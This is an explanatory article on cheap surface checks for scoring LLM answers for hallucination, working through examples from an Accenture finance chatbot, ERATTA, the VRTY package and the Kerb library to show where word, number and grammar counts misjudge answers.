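# Scoring LLM answers for hallucination with word, number and grammar checks

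## What these modules check and how they are tested

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state things that are false or that go beyond the document a user supplied. This is usually called hallucination. Companies that build products on these models often add a module that scores each answer for hallucination before the user relies on it. Some modules pass the answer to a second language model. The ones described here need much less computation. They compare the answer's words and numbers with the prompt or a source text, test the grammar, add up the results and often show a label such as "high confidence". These are surface checks, which work on visible words, digits and punctuation and do not model what the text means.

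In an invented example, the prompt is "The plan costs $40 a month for 12 months. What is the yearly total?" Answer A, "The yearly total is $480", is right, and answer B, "The yearly total is $40", is wrong. A simple module averages three parts: the share of the answer's content words (leaving out "the", "is" and the like) found in the prompt, the share of its numbers found there, and a grammar mark of 1 or 0. Both answers are grammatical and their content words, "yearly" and "total", are in the prompt, so both get 1 for words and 1 for grammar. The prompt contains 40 but not 480, so A scores (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67 and B scores (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1.0. If the module shows "high confidence" from 0.8 upward, only the wrong answer gets the label.

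The example puts the module at a disadvantage because the question requires a multiplication. If the user had asked for the monthly price, the correct answer, "$40", would have scored 1.0 and a made-up "$45" would have scored 0.67.

### From raw text to three checks

The first step is to split an answer into sentences and then into tokens, which are words, numbers and punctuation marks. Python developers usually do this with NLTK (the Natural Language Toolkit) or spaCy, two free libraries for processing text. Both include lists of stop words, such as "the" and "of", and can reduce words to lemmas, or dictionary forms, so that "costs" matches "cost". They also tag parts of speech and identify named entities, such as people, places, companies, dates and sums of money. spaCy's standard English models add a dependency parse, a tree that links each verb to its subject and objects. NLTK users generally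 use an outside parser for that.

Scoring an answer sentence by sentence can show which parts are wrong. Cheung (2025), in *Hallucination Detection with Small Language Models*, used questions about a retailer's staff handbook. In one case, the source text gives opening hours of 9 AM to 5 PM, Sunday to Saturday, and a partly right answer has the correct hours but the wrong days. A single score for the whole answer combines the correct and incorrect parts, so Cheung used spaCy to split each answer into sentences and scored them separately. Cheung scored them with small language models, but the reason for splitting also applies to word counts.

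A contextual check measures word overlap between the answer and the prompt or source text. The program drops stop words, reduces the rest to lemmas and counts matches. In *Guard Rails*, a thread on the DeepLearning.AI forum, a developer who posts as donnrri described a typical method after an off-the-shelf validator had rejected a good answer about vegan pizza. The method uses spaCy to keep only nouns, proper nouns and verbs, runs a fast string search to count how many of them occur in the source, and accepts the answer if the count passes a threshold. It is quick and easy to follow, but it ignores adjectives and numbers, so an answer that changed "vegan cheese" to "regular cheese" could score just as high.

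Removing stop words causes a similar problem. The English lists in both libraries include "not", "up" and "down", so "profits went up" and "profits went down" both become "profits went". spaCy's list also includes number words such as "twelve" and "forty".

A numeric check collects the tokens that look like numbers and searches for each one in the prompt or source text. spaCy can mark number-like tokens and label entities as money, percentages, dates or quantities. The developer still has to decide what counts as the same number, because "1,200", "1200" and "1.2 thousand" are different strings. Finding a number somewhere in the source is also weak evidence that the answer uses it correctly. For example, one of Cheung's wrong answers gives the working hours as 9 AM to 9 PM, and a simple search would pass it because the handbook text contains a 9.

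Some grammar checks are simple rules that catch repeated words or missing full stops. Others test whether a verb agrees with its subject, which requires part-of-speech tags or a parse. A parse alone is little evidence that a sentence is well formed, because spaCy's parser returns a tree for any string of words, even nonsense. Current models also make few grammatical mistakes. In the $40 example, any fluent answer gets 0.33 from the grammar part alone.

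Named entities allow a check that is narrower than word overlap. Lamelas (2026), in *Evaluating Small Decoder-Only Language Models for Grammar Correction and Text Simplification*, used NLTK to tokenize text and spaCy to measure how often a model brings in names that its input lacks. For each of N outputs, Hᵢ is 1 if output i contains at least one entity that is missing from its input, and 0 otherwise. Then:

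named-entity rate = 100 × (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N

If 30 outputs out of 200 contain a new entity, the rate is 15%. An output with one stray date counts as much as one with ten invented people, and a long output has more chances to include a new entity than a short one. Lamelas found higher rates for fine-tuned small models than for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and attributed this partly to the extra text that the small models produced when they were supposed to simplify. The rate may count a correction from "Pariss" to "Paris" as a new entity, and it misses errors that add no entities, such as a summary that swaps the buyer and the seller in a takeover. It fails on the $40 example in the same way as the numeric check, because spaCy would normally tag "$480" as a new sum of money.

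### A finance chatbot with six checks

A real module very similar to the invented one comes from the consultancy Accenture. *Hallucination-minimized Data-to-answer Framework for Financial Decision-makers* (Roychowdhury, Alvarez and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that answers questions from tables of financial data and has a scoring module built on NLTK. According to a short companion paper, *Journey of Hallucination-minimized Generative AI Solutions for Financial Decision Makers* (Roychowdhury, 2023), the module scores contextual, numeric and grammatical accuracy as well as uniqueness, using libraries such as NLTK and spaCy. The longer paper divides this scoring into six yes-or-no checks.

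| Check | The answer gets 1 when |
|---|---|
| s1, question-answer continuity | question and answer contain the same named entities |
| s2, numeric hallucination | every number in the answer also occurs in the retrieved data |
| s3, uniqueness from prompt | the answer copies no run of 10 to 12 words from the prompt |
| s4, numeric sensibility | words and signs agree, so that no "increase" comes with a negative number |
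| s5, context warning | the retrieved data mix different sizes and financial metrics |
| s6, contextual continuity | the entities in each sentence match those in the retrieved data |

The module adds up the six marks. Five or six give "High" confidence, three or four give "Medium", and anything less gives "Low". An answer whose only fault is an invented revenue figure fails only s2, so it is still rated High. The two answers about the $40 plan would both be rated High too, provided they passed the other five checks.

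Some of the definitions are odd. Roychowdhury and colleagues present s4 as a test for grammatical flaws, but it compares the direction of a word with the sign of a number. Their printed formula gives 0 to any sentence with neither a positive nor a negative trend, which can't be how the code runs, since the average s4 score was above 0.9. The definition of s5, the context warning, is more troubling. It sets s5 to 1 when the context is muddled, which adds a point towards High, but in the results they read a 0 as the sign of a muddled context. One of these must be a slip, and which one it is determines whether a muddled context adds that point.

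The number rule makes more sense inside this chatbot than it does in the $40 example. Before anyone asks a question, the system turns its tables into sentences, including sentences that state maximums, minimums, trends and predictions from separate analytical software. The language model isn't supposed to do arithmetic. If users want a yearly total, a sentence with that total should already be in the retrieved data, and a number from anywhere else is suspect. The rule causes problems when it is applied to a chatbot that does its own arithmetic.

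Roychowdhury and colleagues ran the module on 356,000 curated questions. The number check, s2, failed less than 10% of the time, from which they infer that the model (davinci-003, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3) made up numbers in under 10% of answers. The two entity checks, s1 and s6, failed more than 20% of the time. These rates don't show how often the module is right, because an answer that fails s2 could contain a fabricated figure or a correct sum, and an answer that passes could attach a real figure to the wrong region. Somebody has to read the answers and mark them right or wrong to tell these cases apart.

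The successor system, *ERATTA* (Roychowdhury, Krema and colleagues, 2024), has the same problem. It replaces prepared sentences with database queries. A language model writes an SQL query, the database returns a small table, and another prompt turns that table into an answer. Five checks built on spaCy follow. The number check compares the answer with the returned table, and a new query check looks for the conditions in the user's question inside the SQL, which catches a mistake before it reaches the answer. On 500 variants of 60 questions about energy, water and emissions, the number check had the lowest average, 89.09%. The entity check and the check on words like "increase" averaged 94.55%.

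One of the paper's sample questions asks for revenue growth in the Northeast compared with the previous quarter. The SQL fetches revenue totals for the two quarters but no growth figure. The answer scored 1 on every check, including the number check. Under the published formula, an answer that calculated the growth percentage would have scored 0 on the number check, unless that percentage happened to match a number in the table. The answer with the perfect score may therefore have left the user to calculate the growth.

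### Agreement with a text and agreement with the world

Suppose a clerk types a profit of $7 million into the source table as $70 million, and the chatbot repeats $70 million. The answer is faithful, because it agrees with the table, but it isn't factual, because the actual profit was $7 million. An answer can also be factual but unfaithful, as when a chatbot ignores an outdated document and gives the correct current figure from its training. *HalluciNot* (2025) similarly distinguishes contextual hallucinations from common-knowledge ones, and introduces a detector for both.

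Surface checks have no access to the world, so they can offer at most indirect evidence about faithfulness. *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025), a review of 64 articles on fact-checking with language models, points out that text with a high overlap score may still be factually incorrect. The software library documented in Future AGI's *Hallucination Detection* includes a "faithfulness" score that relies on word overlap unless the developer installs an additional model. The documentation's sample answer describes the Eiffel Tower as 330 metres tall and located in Berlin. Of the seven tokens that remain after stop words are removed, only "Berlin" is wrong.

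The text that the module compares the answer with also matters. If the prompt contains only a question, overlap mostly measures whether the answer stays on topic. If the question asks for the capital of Australia, "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares as many words with it as "The capital of Australia is Canberra". A source text that mentions Canberra but not Sydney would distinguish the two answers.

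Many products blur this distinction by pasting the source text into the prompt. The Accenture chatbot's prompt also holds instructions, definitions and a sample question with its answer. Roychowdhury and colleagues sensibly restrict their number check to the retrieved data, because a module that searched the whole prompt would accept a number from the sample answer as support. Their uniqueness check uses the whole prompt, so an answer loses a point if it quotes twelve words of the source exactly.

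Other detectors use no reference text. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) turn various measures of a model's uncertainty into scores between 0 and 1, which developers can combine with adjustable weights. These scores look the same as those from a surface check, but they are based on the model's uncertainty rather than a comparison with reference text.

### Counting what a check catches

Testing a check requires answers that people or another trusted method have already marked right or wrong. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and a check flags some of the 1,000 as suspect.

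| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Right answers | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of wrong answers that the check flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, here 80 out of 260, or 31%. The base rate is the share of all answers that are wrong, here 10%. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 answers that the check sorts correctly, here 80%, but a check that never flags anything would reach 90%. Rahman and colleagues warn that all these classification measures can mislead when one kind of answer far outnumbers the other.

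Precision depends heavily on the base rate. If the same check, which flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, runs on 500 wrong answers and 500 right ones, it flags 400 wrong answers and 100 right ones. Its precision rises from 31% to 80%, even though the check itself has not improved.

For checks that give a graded score, researchers often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.0. The table gives 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer. The check flags only the wrong answer in 57,600 pairs and flags both or neither in 28,800, so the AUROC is (57,600 + 28,800/2)/90,000 = 0.80. In the $40 example, the module ranks the right answer as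 more suspect in the only pair, so the AUROC is 0.

AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing detectors across datasets. It doesn't measure calibration, which is how closely a stated confidence matches the share of answers at that confidence that are right, or show how many false alarms a user would face. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) reports an AUROC of 0.89 for a detector that weighs the disagreement among several sampled answers against the available evidence. A baseline that used only the disagreement scored 0.50. The test set of 200 financial answers used artificial hallucinations and was deliberately balanced between good and bad answers. The detector's average precision of 0.90 depends on that balance and would be lower in a product where one answer in ten is wrong.

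In published results, it is also easy to overlook which answers count as the target and how many questions were tested. Cheung measured how well the models picked out right answers, so one model's precision of 0.89 means that 89% of the answers it accepted were right, and its recall of 0.56 means that it accepted 56% of the right answers. *A Hybrid Framework for Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) combines entity overlap and a number check with several heavier methods, including a small language model, and reports 88% accuracy on 50 questions. With so few questions, the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 76% to 94%.

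### Why developers choose them

The main advantages of word and number checks are price and speed, since they run on an ordinary processor for next to nothing. *Token-Level Truth*, a blog post from vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, puts the cost of using GPT-4 to judge an answer at 1 to 3 cents and 2 to 5 seconds per request. The post promotes a rival detector, and GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the price gap is probably smaller today. Still, at those rates one pass over Accenture's 356,000 test questions would cost $3,560 to $10,680, and the team compared confidence scores across eight weekly versions.

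They also give the same result every time. vLLM lists inconsistency among the faults of language-model judges, since the same input can produce different verdicts. pkgstats' *hallucinate check*, a listing for a JavaScript package, advertises that the package makes no model calls and gives identical output for identical input. The package also reports each finding with its exact position in the text. A developer who reads "480 does not occur in the source", rather than just a score of 0.67, can see within seconds whether the complaint is fair and can fix the rule if it isn't.

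Surface checks often run alongside a stronger method. In *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service*, Wang, Wang and colleagues combine named-entity recognition with an entailment model, a classifier trained to judge whether one text supports another. *Hallucination detection for LLM apps*, a guide from the software vendor Langfuse, describes a cheaper setup in which free code flags answers that lack citations or contain numbers absent from the context, and only those answers go to a paid language-model judge.

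With the counts in the table, the judge would check 260 answers instead of 1,000. The judge can clear the 180 false alarms, so low precision does little harm in this set-up. Low recall does real harm because the 20 wrong answers that the free check misses never reach the judge. If the free check looks only at numbers, the correct $480 goes to the judge, which adds the cost of confirming it, and the incorrect $40 goes straight to the user.

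## VRTY: scoring an answer by its overlap with the prompt

Accenture's chatbot compares each answer with the data it has retrieved, but VRTY, a Python package that a developer with the GitHub name Sundeyp released in 2026, uses only the prompt and the answer. It adds up four measures of word use to give a score between 0 and 1, without calling a model or using anything outside Python's standard library. The documentation gives every formula, so anyone can check a score by hand, and it includes an example in which a wrong answer scores higher than the right one.

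### TF-IDF and cosine similarity

VRTY compares texts with a method that comes from search engines. TF-IDF, short for term frequency times inverse document frequency, gives each word in a text a weight. Term frequency is how often the word occurs in that text. Inverse document frequency (IDF) is higher for words that are rare in a large collection of other documents, so "the" counts for little and "kangaroo" for a lot. scikit-learn's *Feature extraction*, a guide to the text tools in a popular machine-learning library, gives this formula for a collection of n documents, of which df(t) contain the word t:

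idf(t) = log((1 + n)/(1 + df(t))) + 1

VRTY uses a collection of about 5,400 documents, each a 200-word piece of an old book. With natural logarithms, a word in all of them has an IDF of 1, a word in 54 of them has 5.6, and a word in none of them has 9.6.

Each text then becomes a vector, a list of numbers with one entry per word. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors a and b:

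cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …)/(|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 if two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 if they have no words in common. According to lecture slides from the University of North Carolina, the formula divides by length because longer documents are more likely to contain any given search term and would otherwise have an unfair advantage.

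The vectors don't record word order, so "France is the capital of Paris" gets the same score as "Paris is the capital of France".

### Four parts and their weights

| Part | Weight | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.35 | cosine similarity between the TF-IDF vectors of the prompt and the answer |
| Coherence | 0.20 | average cosine similarity between each sentence of the answer and the next |
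| Completeness | 0.30 | share of the prompt's content words that occur in the answer, weighted by IDF |
| Conciseness | 0.15 | number of different content words in the answer, divided by its total number of words |

To get the composite score, the package multiplies each part by its weight and adds the four results.

Relevance and completeness both measure overlap with the prompt, and together they make up 65% of the score. Completeness depends only on whether the prompt's words appear in the answer, while relevance also falls when the answer contains other words. Conciseness tends to fall as an answer gets longer, because longer texts repeat more of their words. Users can't change the weights, and the documentation doesn't explain how the author chose them.

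### Why "London" beats "Paris"

The documentation scores five answers to the prompt "What is the capital of France?"

| Answer | Relevance | Coherence | Completeness | Conciseness | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.830 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.865 |
| London is the capital of France. | 0.867 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.879 |
| Paris. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.350 |
| London. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.350 |
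| Banana. | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.350 |

The prompt has two content words, "capital" and "France". The Paris sentence contains both, so its completeness is 1. Its coherence is also 1, because VRTY gives full marks to any answer of one sentence. Three of its six words are different content words, which makes its conciseness 0.5. With relevance at 0.8295 before rounding, the sum is:

0.35 × 0.8295 + 0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.865

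For the London sentence only the relevance changes. It rises to 0.867, which brings the total to 0.879 (or 0.878 from the rounded figure).

The two relevance scores differ because of the city names. The prompt's vector has entries for "capital" and "France", and the answer's vector has the same two plus a city that the prompt lacks. That third entry turns the answer's vector away from the prompt's, and a heavier word turns it further. The author puts the gap down to a slight difference in IDF between the two cities. Working backwards from the published scores, "London" weighs about 15% less than "Paris", presumably because English novels mention it more often. If "capital" and "France" each weighed 6, for example, "Paris" would weigh about 5.7 and "London" about 4.9:

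Paris: 72/(√72 × √(72 + 5.7²)) = 0.83

London: 72/(√72 × √(72 + 4.9²)) = 0.87

So the ranking of a right and a wrong answer here depends on how often the old books in the collection mention each city. The same would happen with the Australian example from the previous section. Canberra got its name in 1913, so the word is almost certainly missing from the collection and gets the maximum weight. "Sydney" can't weigh more, so the wrong sentence would score at least as high as the right one.

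The city is also the only new information in the answer, and it lowers the relevance score. An answer that just repeats the question has a relevance of 1. With two content words out of six, its composite is 0.90, which is higher than that of either sentence in the table. The two-word answer "Capital France." would get a perfect 1.0.

One-word answers have the opposite problem. "Paris." shares no words with the prompt, so it gets nothing for relevance or completeness. It gets 0.20 for coherence and 0.15 for conciseness, but an unrelated word like "Banana." would get the same scores.

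### Single sentences, old books and repetition

The author defends giving one-sentence answers full coherence because completeness already penalizes short answers. That is a fair reason not to score their coherence 0, but scoring it 1 adds 0.20 points to every such answer for a comparison the package never made. The package could instead leave coherence out and divide the remaining points by 0.80. "Banana." would then score 0.19 and the Paris sentence 0.83, although London would still score higher.

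Adding a second sentence can also lower an answer's score under this rule. In the answer "Paris is the capital of France. About two million people live there," the two sentences share no content words, so coherence drops from 1 to 0 and the composite can be at most about 0.70. Joining the sentences with "and" brings coherence back to 1. Good prose often replaces a repeated noun with "it" or "there", which this measure counts as a change of topic.

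The IDF weights come from ten public-domain books by authors such as Austen, Melville and Dickens, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 words. Modern terms such as "API" and "kubernetes" are missing, and VRTY gives missing words the maximum weight, whereas scikit-learn ignores words that were not in its training texts. The maximum weight often makes sense for technical questions, because the jargon in a question about an API is usually what the answer should address. But misspelled words also get the maximum weight. If the user asks for the "captial" of France, "captial" gets 9.6, more than any correctly spelled word in the question, and no sensible answer contains it. With the illustrative weights above, the score of the Paris sentence falls from 0.87 to 0.50.

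The author warns that a string of repeated technical terms, "multi-head multi-head attention attention attention transformer transformer transformer", can outscore a substantial paragraph on the same subject. Repeating words lowers conciseness, which contributes at most 0.15 to the score. The paragraph can lose far more because its explanations use words that aren't in the prompt and its sentences may share few words with each other.

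### What NLTK or spaCy would change

VRTY has no stemmer, a program that strips word endings, so "refund" in a prompt doesn't match "refunds" in an answer. Using NLTK's stemmers or spaCy's lemmas would make the relevance and completeness scores fairer to answers that use a different form of a word in the prompt.

Coherence depends on where sentences end, and simple rules can easily split a sentence after "Mr." NLTK's Punkt splitter learns abbreviations from a large body of text, and its documentation shows it handling "Mr. Smith" and "Johann S. Bach" correctly. A better splitter would fix some false breaks but would not help with the two correct sentences about Paris.

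spaCy's entity labels would separate "Paris" and "London" from "Banana", but they would not show which city is the capital of France. Word vectors, which place words with similar uses close together, might go a little further by bringing "Paris" nearer to "France". That would be a measure of association, though, and London is also a European capital that texts often mention alongside France. spaCy's own guide warns that two texts with the same words and different meanings can score as more similar than two texts that express the same meaning in different words. Word vectors would also mean shipping a trained model, which the author set out to avoid.

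### Malformed, off-topic and padded answers

VRTY's documentation states near the top that the package "does not check whether the answer is true", and it lists seven limitations, including the London example. The author recommends using VRTY to catch malformed, off-topic or padded output, together with a separate fact-check or human review where correctness matters. It is fairer to judge the package on how well it catches such output.

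The author also warns against using one threshold for everything. Short factual questions typically score 0.70 to 0.90 when the answer echoes the question. Customer-support answers score 0.20 to 0.40, and open-ended prose such as emails and summaries scores 0.15 to 0.35. The documentation calls these ranges "calibration bands", but they only describe typical scores and don't show how many answers at each score are right. For most uses, the documentation advises developers to score a known good answer to the same prompt and set the threshold at 70% to 90% of its score.

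VRTY detects only some kinds of malformed output. An empty answer gets 0 on every part, which makes it easy to flag. Text in Chinese, Arabic or Cyrillic script is removed before scoring, so an answer in the wrong script should also get 0. VRTY doesn't detect broken grammar, and gives "France capital the of is Paris" 0.865, the same score as the original sentence. The package also ignores everything after the first 2,048 tokens, so a long answer can become incoherent near the end without getting a lower score.

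Short off-topic answers can pass the check. Suppose a customer asks how to reset a password and the chatbot replies "Bananas grow in warm countries." Relevance and completeness are both 0, but the reply is a single sentence and four of its five words are different content words, so it scores 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.32. If a good support answer scores 0.35, in the upper half of the typical range, the strictest suggested threshold is 0.315 and the off-topic reply passes.

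If a chatbot gives the Paris sentence ten times, relevance, coherence and completeness stay the same and conciseness falls to 3/60, or 0.05. The padded answer still passes, because its composite score of 0.80 is above the strictest threshold of 0.78. Filler such as "Great question!" does lower the score, since it adds words that aren't in the prompt, but a useful extra detail lowers it for the same reason.

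In both cases, the separate scores are more informative than the composite. Users could spot the bananas answer from its relevance of 0 and the tenfold repetition from its conciseness of 0.05. The author tells users to read the breakdown and to add a check for length and repetition, but a relevance threshold would still reject "Paris."

Longer answers give the comparison more words to match. The author's benchmarks cover only speed and repeatability, so the best evidence comes from essay marking, where researchers have long used TF-IDF similarity to detect off-topic essays. In *Sentence Similarity Measures for Fine-Grained Estimation of Topical Relevance in Learner Essays*, Rei and Cummins (2016) tested how well several methods could match single sentences from learners' essays to the prompts they answered. On 60 prompts averaging 107 words, TF-IDF picked the right prompt 37.2% of the time,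 more often than any other method, compared with 22.4% for always guessing the most common prompt. On another 13 prompts averaging 19 words, TF-IDF was right 32.3% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the constant guess and 51.5% for word vectors with learned weights. Rei and Cummins explain that the long prompts contained specific names and keywords that students were expected to use. Many questions to chatbots are more like the short prompts.

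It is hard to judge whether a single sentence is off-topic, because even a good essay contains sentences that have little to do with the prompt. *Transformer-based Joint Modelling for Automatic Essay Scoring and Off-Topic Detection* (2024) tested whole essays and reported F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R). Across eight prompts in one collection, the F1 of TF-IDF similarity ranged from 0.28 to 0.81. At its worst, only 21% of the essays it flagged were off-topic, and it found 45% of the off-topic essays. The paper's own detector, built on the language model BERT, scored between 0.78 and 0.97. It also found most essays padded with repeated sentences and most gibberish built from a prompt's keywords. However, it needs a set of graded essays for each prompt, which a developer with a new chatbot won't have.

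VRTY therefore has a narrower use than the author suggests. It is most likely to help when the prompt is long and specific and a good answer has to mention its details, such as a request for an email that must include a name, a product and a delivery problem. It also works well for comparing versions of a chatbot on a fixed set of prompts. On the specified Python version it returns identical output for identical input, and on the author's computer it scored 99% of 2,000-token answers in under 3 milliseconds each. If completeness drops sharply after an update, the new version is using fewer of the prompt's words, and a developer can read those answers to check whether they got worse.

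## Kerb: word support in a source text, and grammar rules

*Kerb*, ApX Machine Learning's free Python library for building applications on language models, can compare an answer with a source text, whereas VRTY can only compare it with the prompt. This makes a word count more likely to expose an unsupported claim. The Python package index lists version 0.2.1, and the documentation site includes the source code of the hallucination, faithfulness and fluency functions, none of which calls a model. The code is short enough to work through by hand, and the results often differ from what the documentation describes.

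### The 30% rule

Kerb's hallucination function cuts the answer into sentences at every full stop, question mark and exclamation mark. It drops 18 common words, such as "the", "of" and "was", and looks for each remaining word in the source text:

support = remaining words that occur in the source / all remaining words

A sentence with support below 0.3 counts as unsupported. The hallucination score is the share of unsupported sentences, and the answer passes if that share is also below 0.3.

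Kerb's *Evaluation Module*, the library's reference page, gives an example with the answer "Paris is the capital of Germany", the source "Paris is the capital of France" and an expected hallucination score above 0.5. Three words remain in the answer: "paris", "capital" and "germany". The source contains two of them, so support is 2/3, or 0.67. But the sentence counts as supported at that level, so the hallucination score is 0 and the answer passes. The named-entity check that Lamelas used would have caught the error, because "Germany" doesn't occur in the source.

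A longer example has the same problem. Kerb's *Quality Assessment for LLM Outputs*, a demonstration script, uses a source about Guido van Rossum's creation of Python and its release in 1991. The script labels the answer "Python was created by Dennis Ritchie in 1985 for systems programming" as "Highly hallucinated". Of the answer's seven remaining words, the source contains "python", "created" and "programming". Support is 3/7, or 0.43, so the answer scores 0 and passes, like the accurate one.

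Developers can change the threshold for a sentence. At 0.7, the function would flag both the Paris answer and the Ritchie answer, but it would also flag a climate-text summary with support of 0.59, which the same script labels faithful. The documentation wrongly describes the setting as "lower = stricter". A developer who followed this to catch the Paris answer would lower the threshold and flag fewer sentences.

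The second threshold can let invented sentences through in longer answers. If two sentences out of ten are entirely invented, the score is 0.2 and the answer passes. An empty source text also produces a score of 0, which the documentation defines as no hallucination. If a chatbot's document search fails and returns nothing, any answer it makes up would therefore get the best possible score.

### An "entailment" option that counts words

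The default method of Kerb's faithfulness function again counts words, although its name, "entailment", suggests a trained entailment model. It drops 16 common words and treats a sentence as supported if the source contains more than half of the sentence's remaining words. A comment in the code calls this a heuristic, but the result that a developer sees gives the method only as "entailment". Future AGI's documentation describes its own word count more clearly, as a "less accurate word-overlap heuristic".

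The higher threshold helps a little. The Ritchie answer now has eight words, because this list keeps "was", and the source contains four of them. The function requires more than half, so it gives the answer a faithfulness of 0, while the hallucination function still reports no hallucination. The Paris answer has support of 0.67 under both rules and gets a perfect faithfulness score of 1.

The script's climate example is a favorable case for the method. The source describes human activities as the primary drivers of climate change, and an unfaithful summary calls it a natural cycle. Both functions flag the summary because only 4 of its 15 remaining words occur in the source. They would miss a contradiction that reuses the source's words, such as "Scientists agree that human activities are not the primary drivers", because 7 of its 8 remaining words occur in the source.

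The script prints "UNFAITHFUL" for both climate summaries, even though the faithful one scores 1. This is because the faithfulness function never fills in the result's pass field, and the script treats an empty field as a failure.

Both functions also search for each word as a string of characters anywhere in the source, which adds false support. If the source gives a delivery time of 15 days, an answer of 5 days gets full support because "15" contains "5". Similarly, "not" matches any source that contains "notice" or "another". This matching is somewhat useful because "refund" in an answer matches "refunds" in the source, but "refunds" in an answer doesn't match "refund" in the source.

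Punctuation has the opposite effect. The code leaves commas attached to words, so "superposition," in an answer doesn't match "superposition states" in a source. That comma changes the result for another of the script's answers, an explanation of quantum computing. Only 5 of the 17 words in its second sentence appear in the source (0.29), so the function flags it. Without the comma, the count would be 6 of 17 (0.35) and the sentence would pass. The flag is defensible because the sentence makes a claim about speed that the source doesn't contain, but it shouldn't depend on a comma.

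### Swapped roles, negation, dates and paraphrase

Suppose the source is "The museum lent the painting to the gallery in 2019." The function drops the common words and keeps "museum", "lent", "painting", "gallery" and "2019".

| Change | Answer | Support | Hallucination function | "Entailment" option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped roles | The gallery lent the painting to the museum in 2019. | 5/5 | pass | supported |
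| Negation | The museum never lent the painting to the gallery. | 4/5 | pass | supported |
| Changed date | The museum lent the painting to the gallery in 2012. | 4/5 | pass | supported |
| Correct paraphrase | The gallery borrowed the picture from the museum. | 2/5 | pass | unsupported |
| Looser correct paraphrase | The picture went on loan that year. | 0/5 | fail | unsupported |

All three wrong answers have more support than either of the correct paraphrases, so any threshold that flags a wrong answer also flags both paraphrases.

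Negation is especially difficult for a word count to handle because it changes a sentence's meaning but few of its words. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes test cases in which inserting "not" into a true claim about the football club Bayern Munich made it false, and adding "did not" to a false claim about the actor Michael Sheen made it true. Suppose a false claim has eight remaining words and the source contains six of them, which gives support of 0.75. If the source contains neither "did" nor "not", adding them to correct the claim lowers its support to 0.6, or six words out of ten, even though the claim is now true.

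*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced HaluCheck, a collection of more than 42,000 pairs of correct and altered texts in English and Chinese, with the altered texts sorted into obvious, moderate and subtle cases. The paper's sample of an obvious case describes the Israeli music duo Red Axes as Norwegian and changes its founding year from 2010 to 1985 and its base from Tel Aviv to Reykjavik. With the original wording as the source, the two sentences have support of 7/9 and 2/3, so the answer gets a hallucination score of 0 and a faithfulness of 1. The moderate sample, which changes an actress's nationality and two of her television shows, gets the same scores.

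The subtle sample changes several details about a 1940s song and adds an invented citation of *Variety* magazine. Kerb's word count flags the citation because only about a fifth of the words around it occur in the original. But the sentence splitter also cuts the text at the exclamation mark in the song's title and at the full stop in "no. 5", which leaves five pieces. Only one of the five counts as unsupported, so the text scores 0.2 and passes.

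Paraphrase matters because language models often reword things. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) compared the answers of four models with reference summaries. The models scored 0.57% to 7.58% on BLEU-1, which measures shared words, and more than 99% on a measure of similar meaning. Both results need caution, because BLEU also penalizes answers that are shorter than the reference, and a similarity of over 99% for every model suggests that the second measure hardly distinguishes between answers. Still, ApX Machine Learning warns in its own tutorial, *Benchmarking with Evaluation Metrics*, that word-based measures fail when an output is right but uses different words.

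A dependency parse would help with swapped roles. *Fact over Fiction* (2026) used spaCy's parser to find the subject and object of the same verb when creating false translations to train a detector. Its software also edits words by position, so it never changes part of a longer word, which is the kind of error Kerb's matching makes. A checker could use the same parse to compare who lent what in the source and in the answer. It would catch the first row of the museum table, but it could easily reject "the gallery borrowed", where the gallery is rightly the subject. To handle that sentence, the checker would need a model of meaning. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) found that even large language models had trouble beating a trained entailment model on paraphrases.

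### Fluency rules that mostly measure length

Kerb's fluency function starts at 1 and subtracts 0.2 for a repeated word, 0.15 for many very short sentences, 0.1 for "a" before a vowel and 0.1 for heavy punctuation. These penalties total 0.55, so only an empty text can score below 0.45.

The article rule flags "a" followed by a word that starts with a vowel letter. This catches "a apple", but the choice between "a" and "an" depends on sound, so the rule wrongly flags "a university" and misses "a hour". It doesn't check "an", so "an book" passes. It also converts the text to lower case first, so it wrongly flags "Vitamin A is".

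The repetition rule has a more serious flaw. It finds the most frequent word of four or more letters, excluding a few common words, and subtracts 0.2 if that word makes up more than a tenth of the answer's words. An answer under ten words therefore loses 0.2 if it contains even one such word, because a single occurrence is already more than a tenth. The documentation's own example, "This is a well-written sentence.", has five words and scores 0.8, not the documented score of more than 0.8. The answer "Paris." scores 0.55 because it also loses points for being short and for having one punctuation mark per word.

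The demonstration script gives "The quick brown fox jumps gracefully over the lazy dog" a score of 1 and a scrambled version 0.8. The scrambled version scores lower only because it leaves out "gracefully", so it has nine words instead of ten. With that word put back, it would also score 1.

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) has a better test, in which a language model is told to rate fluency from 0 to 4 and ignore facts. The scale includes an example for each rating.

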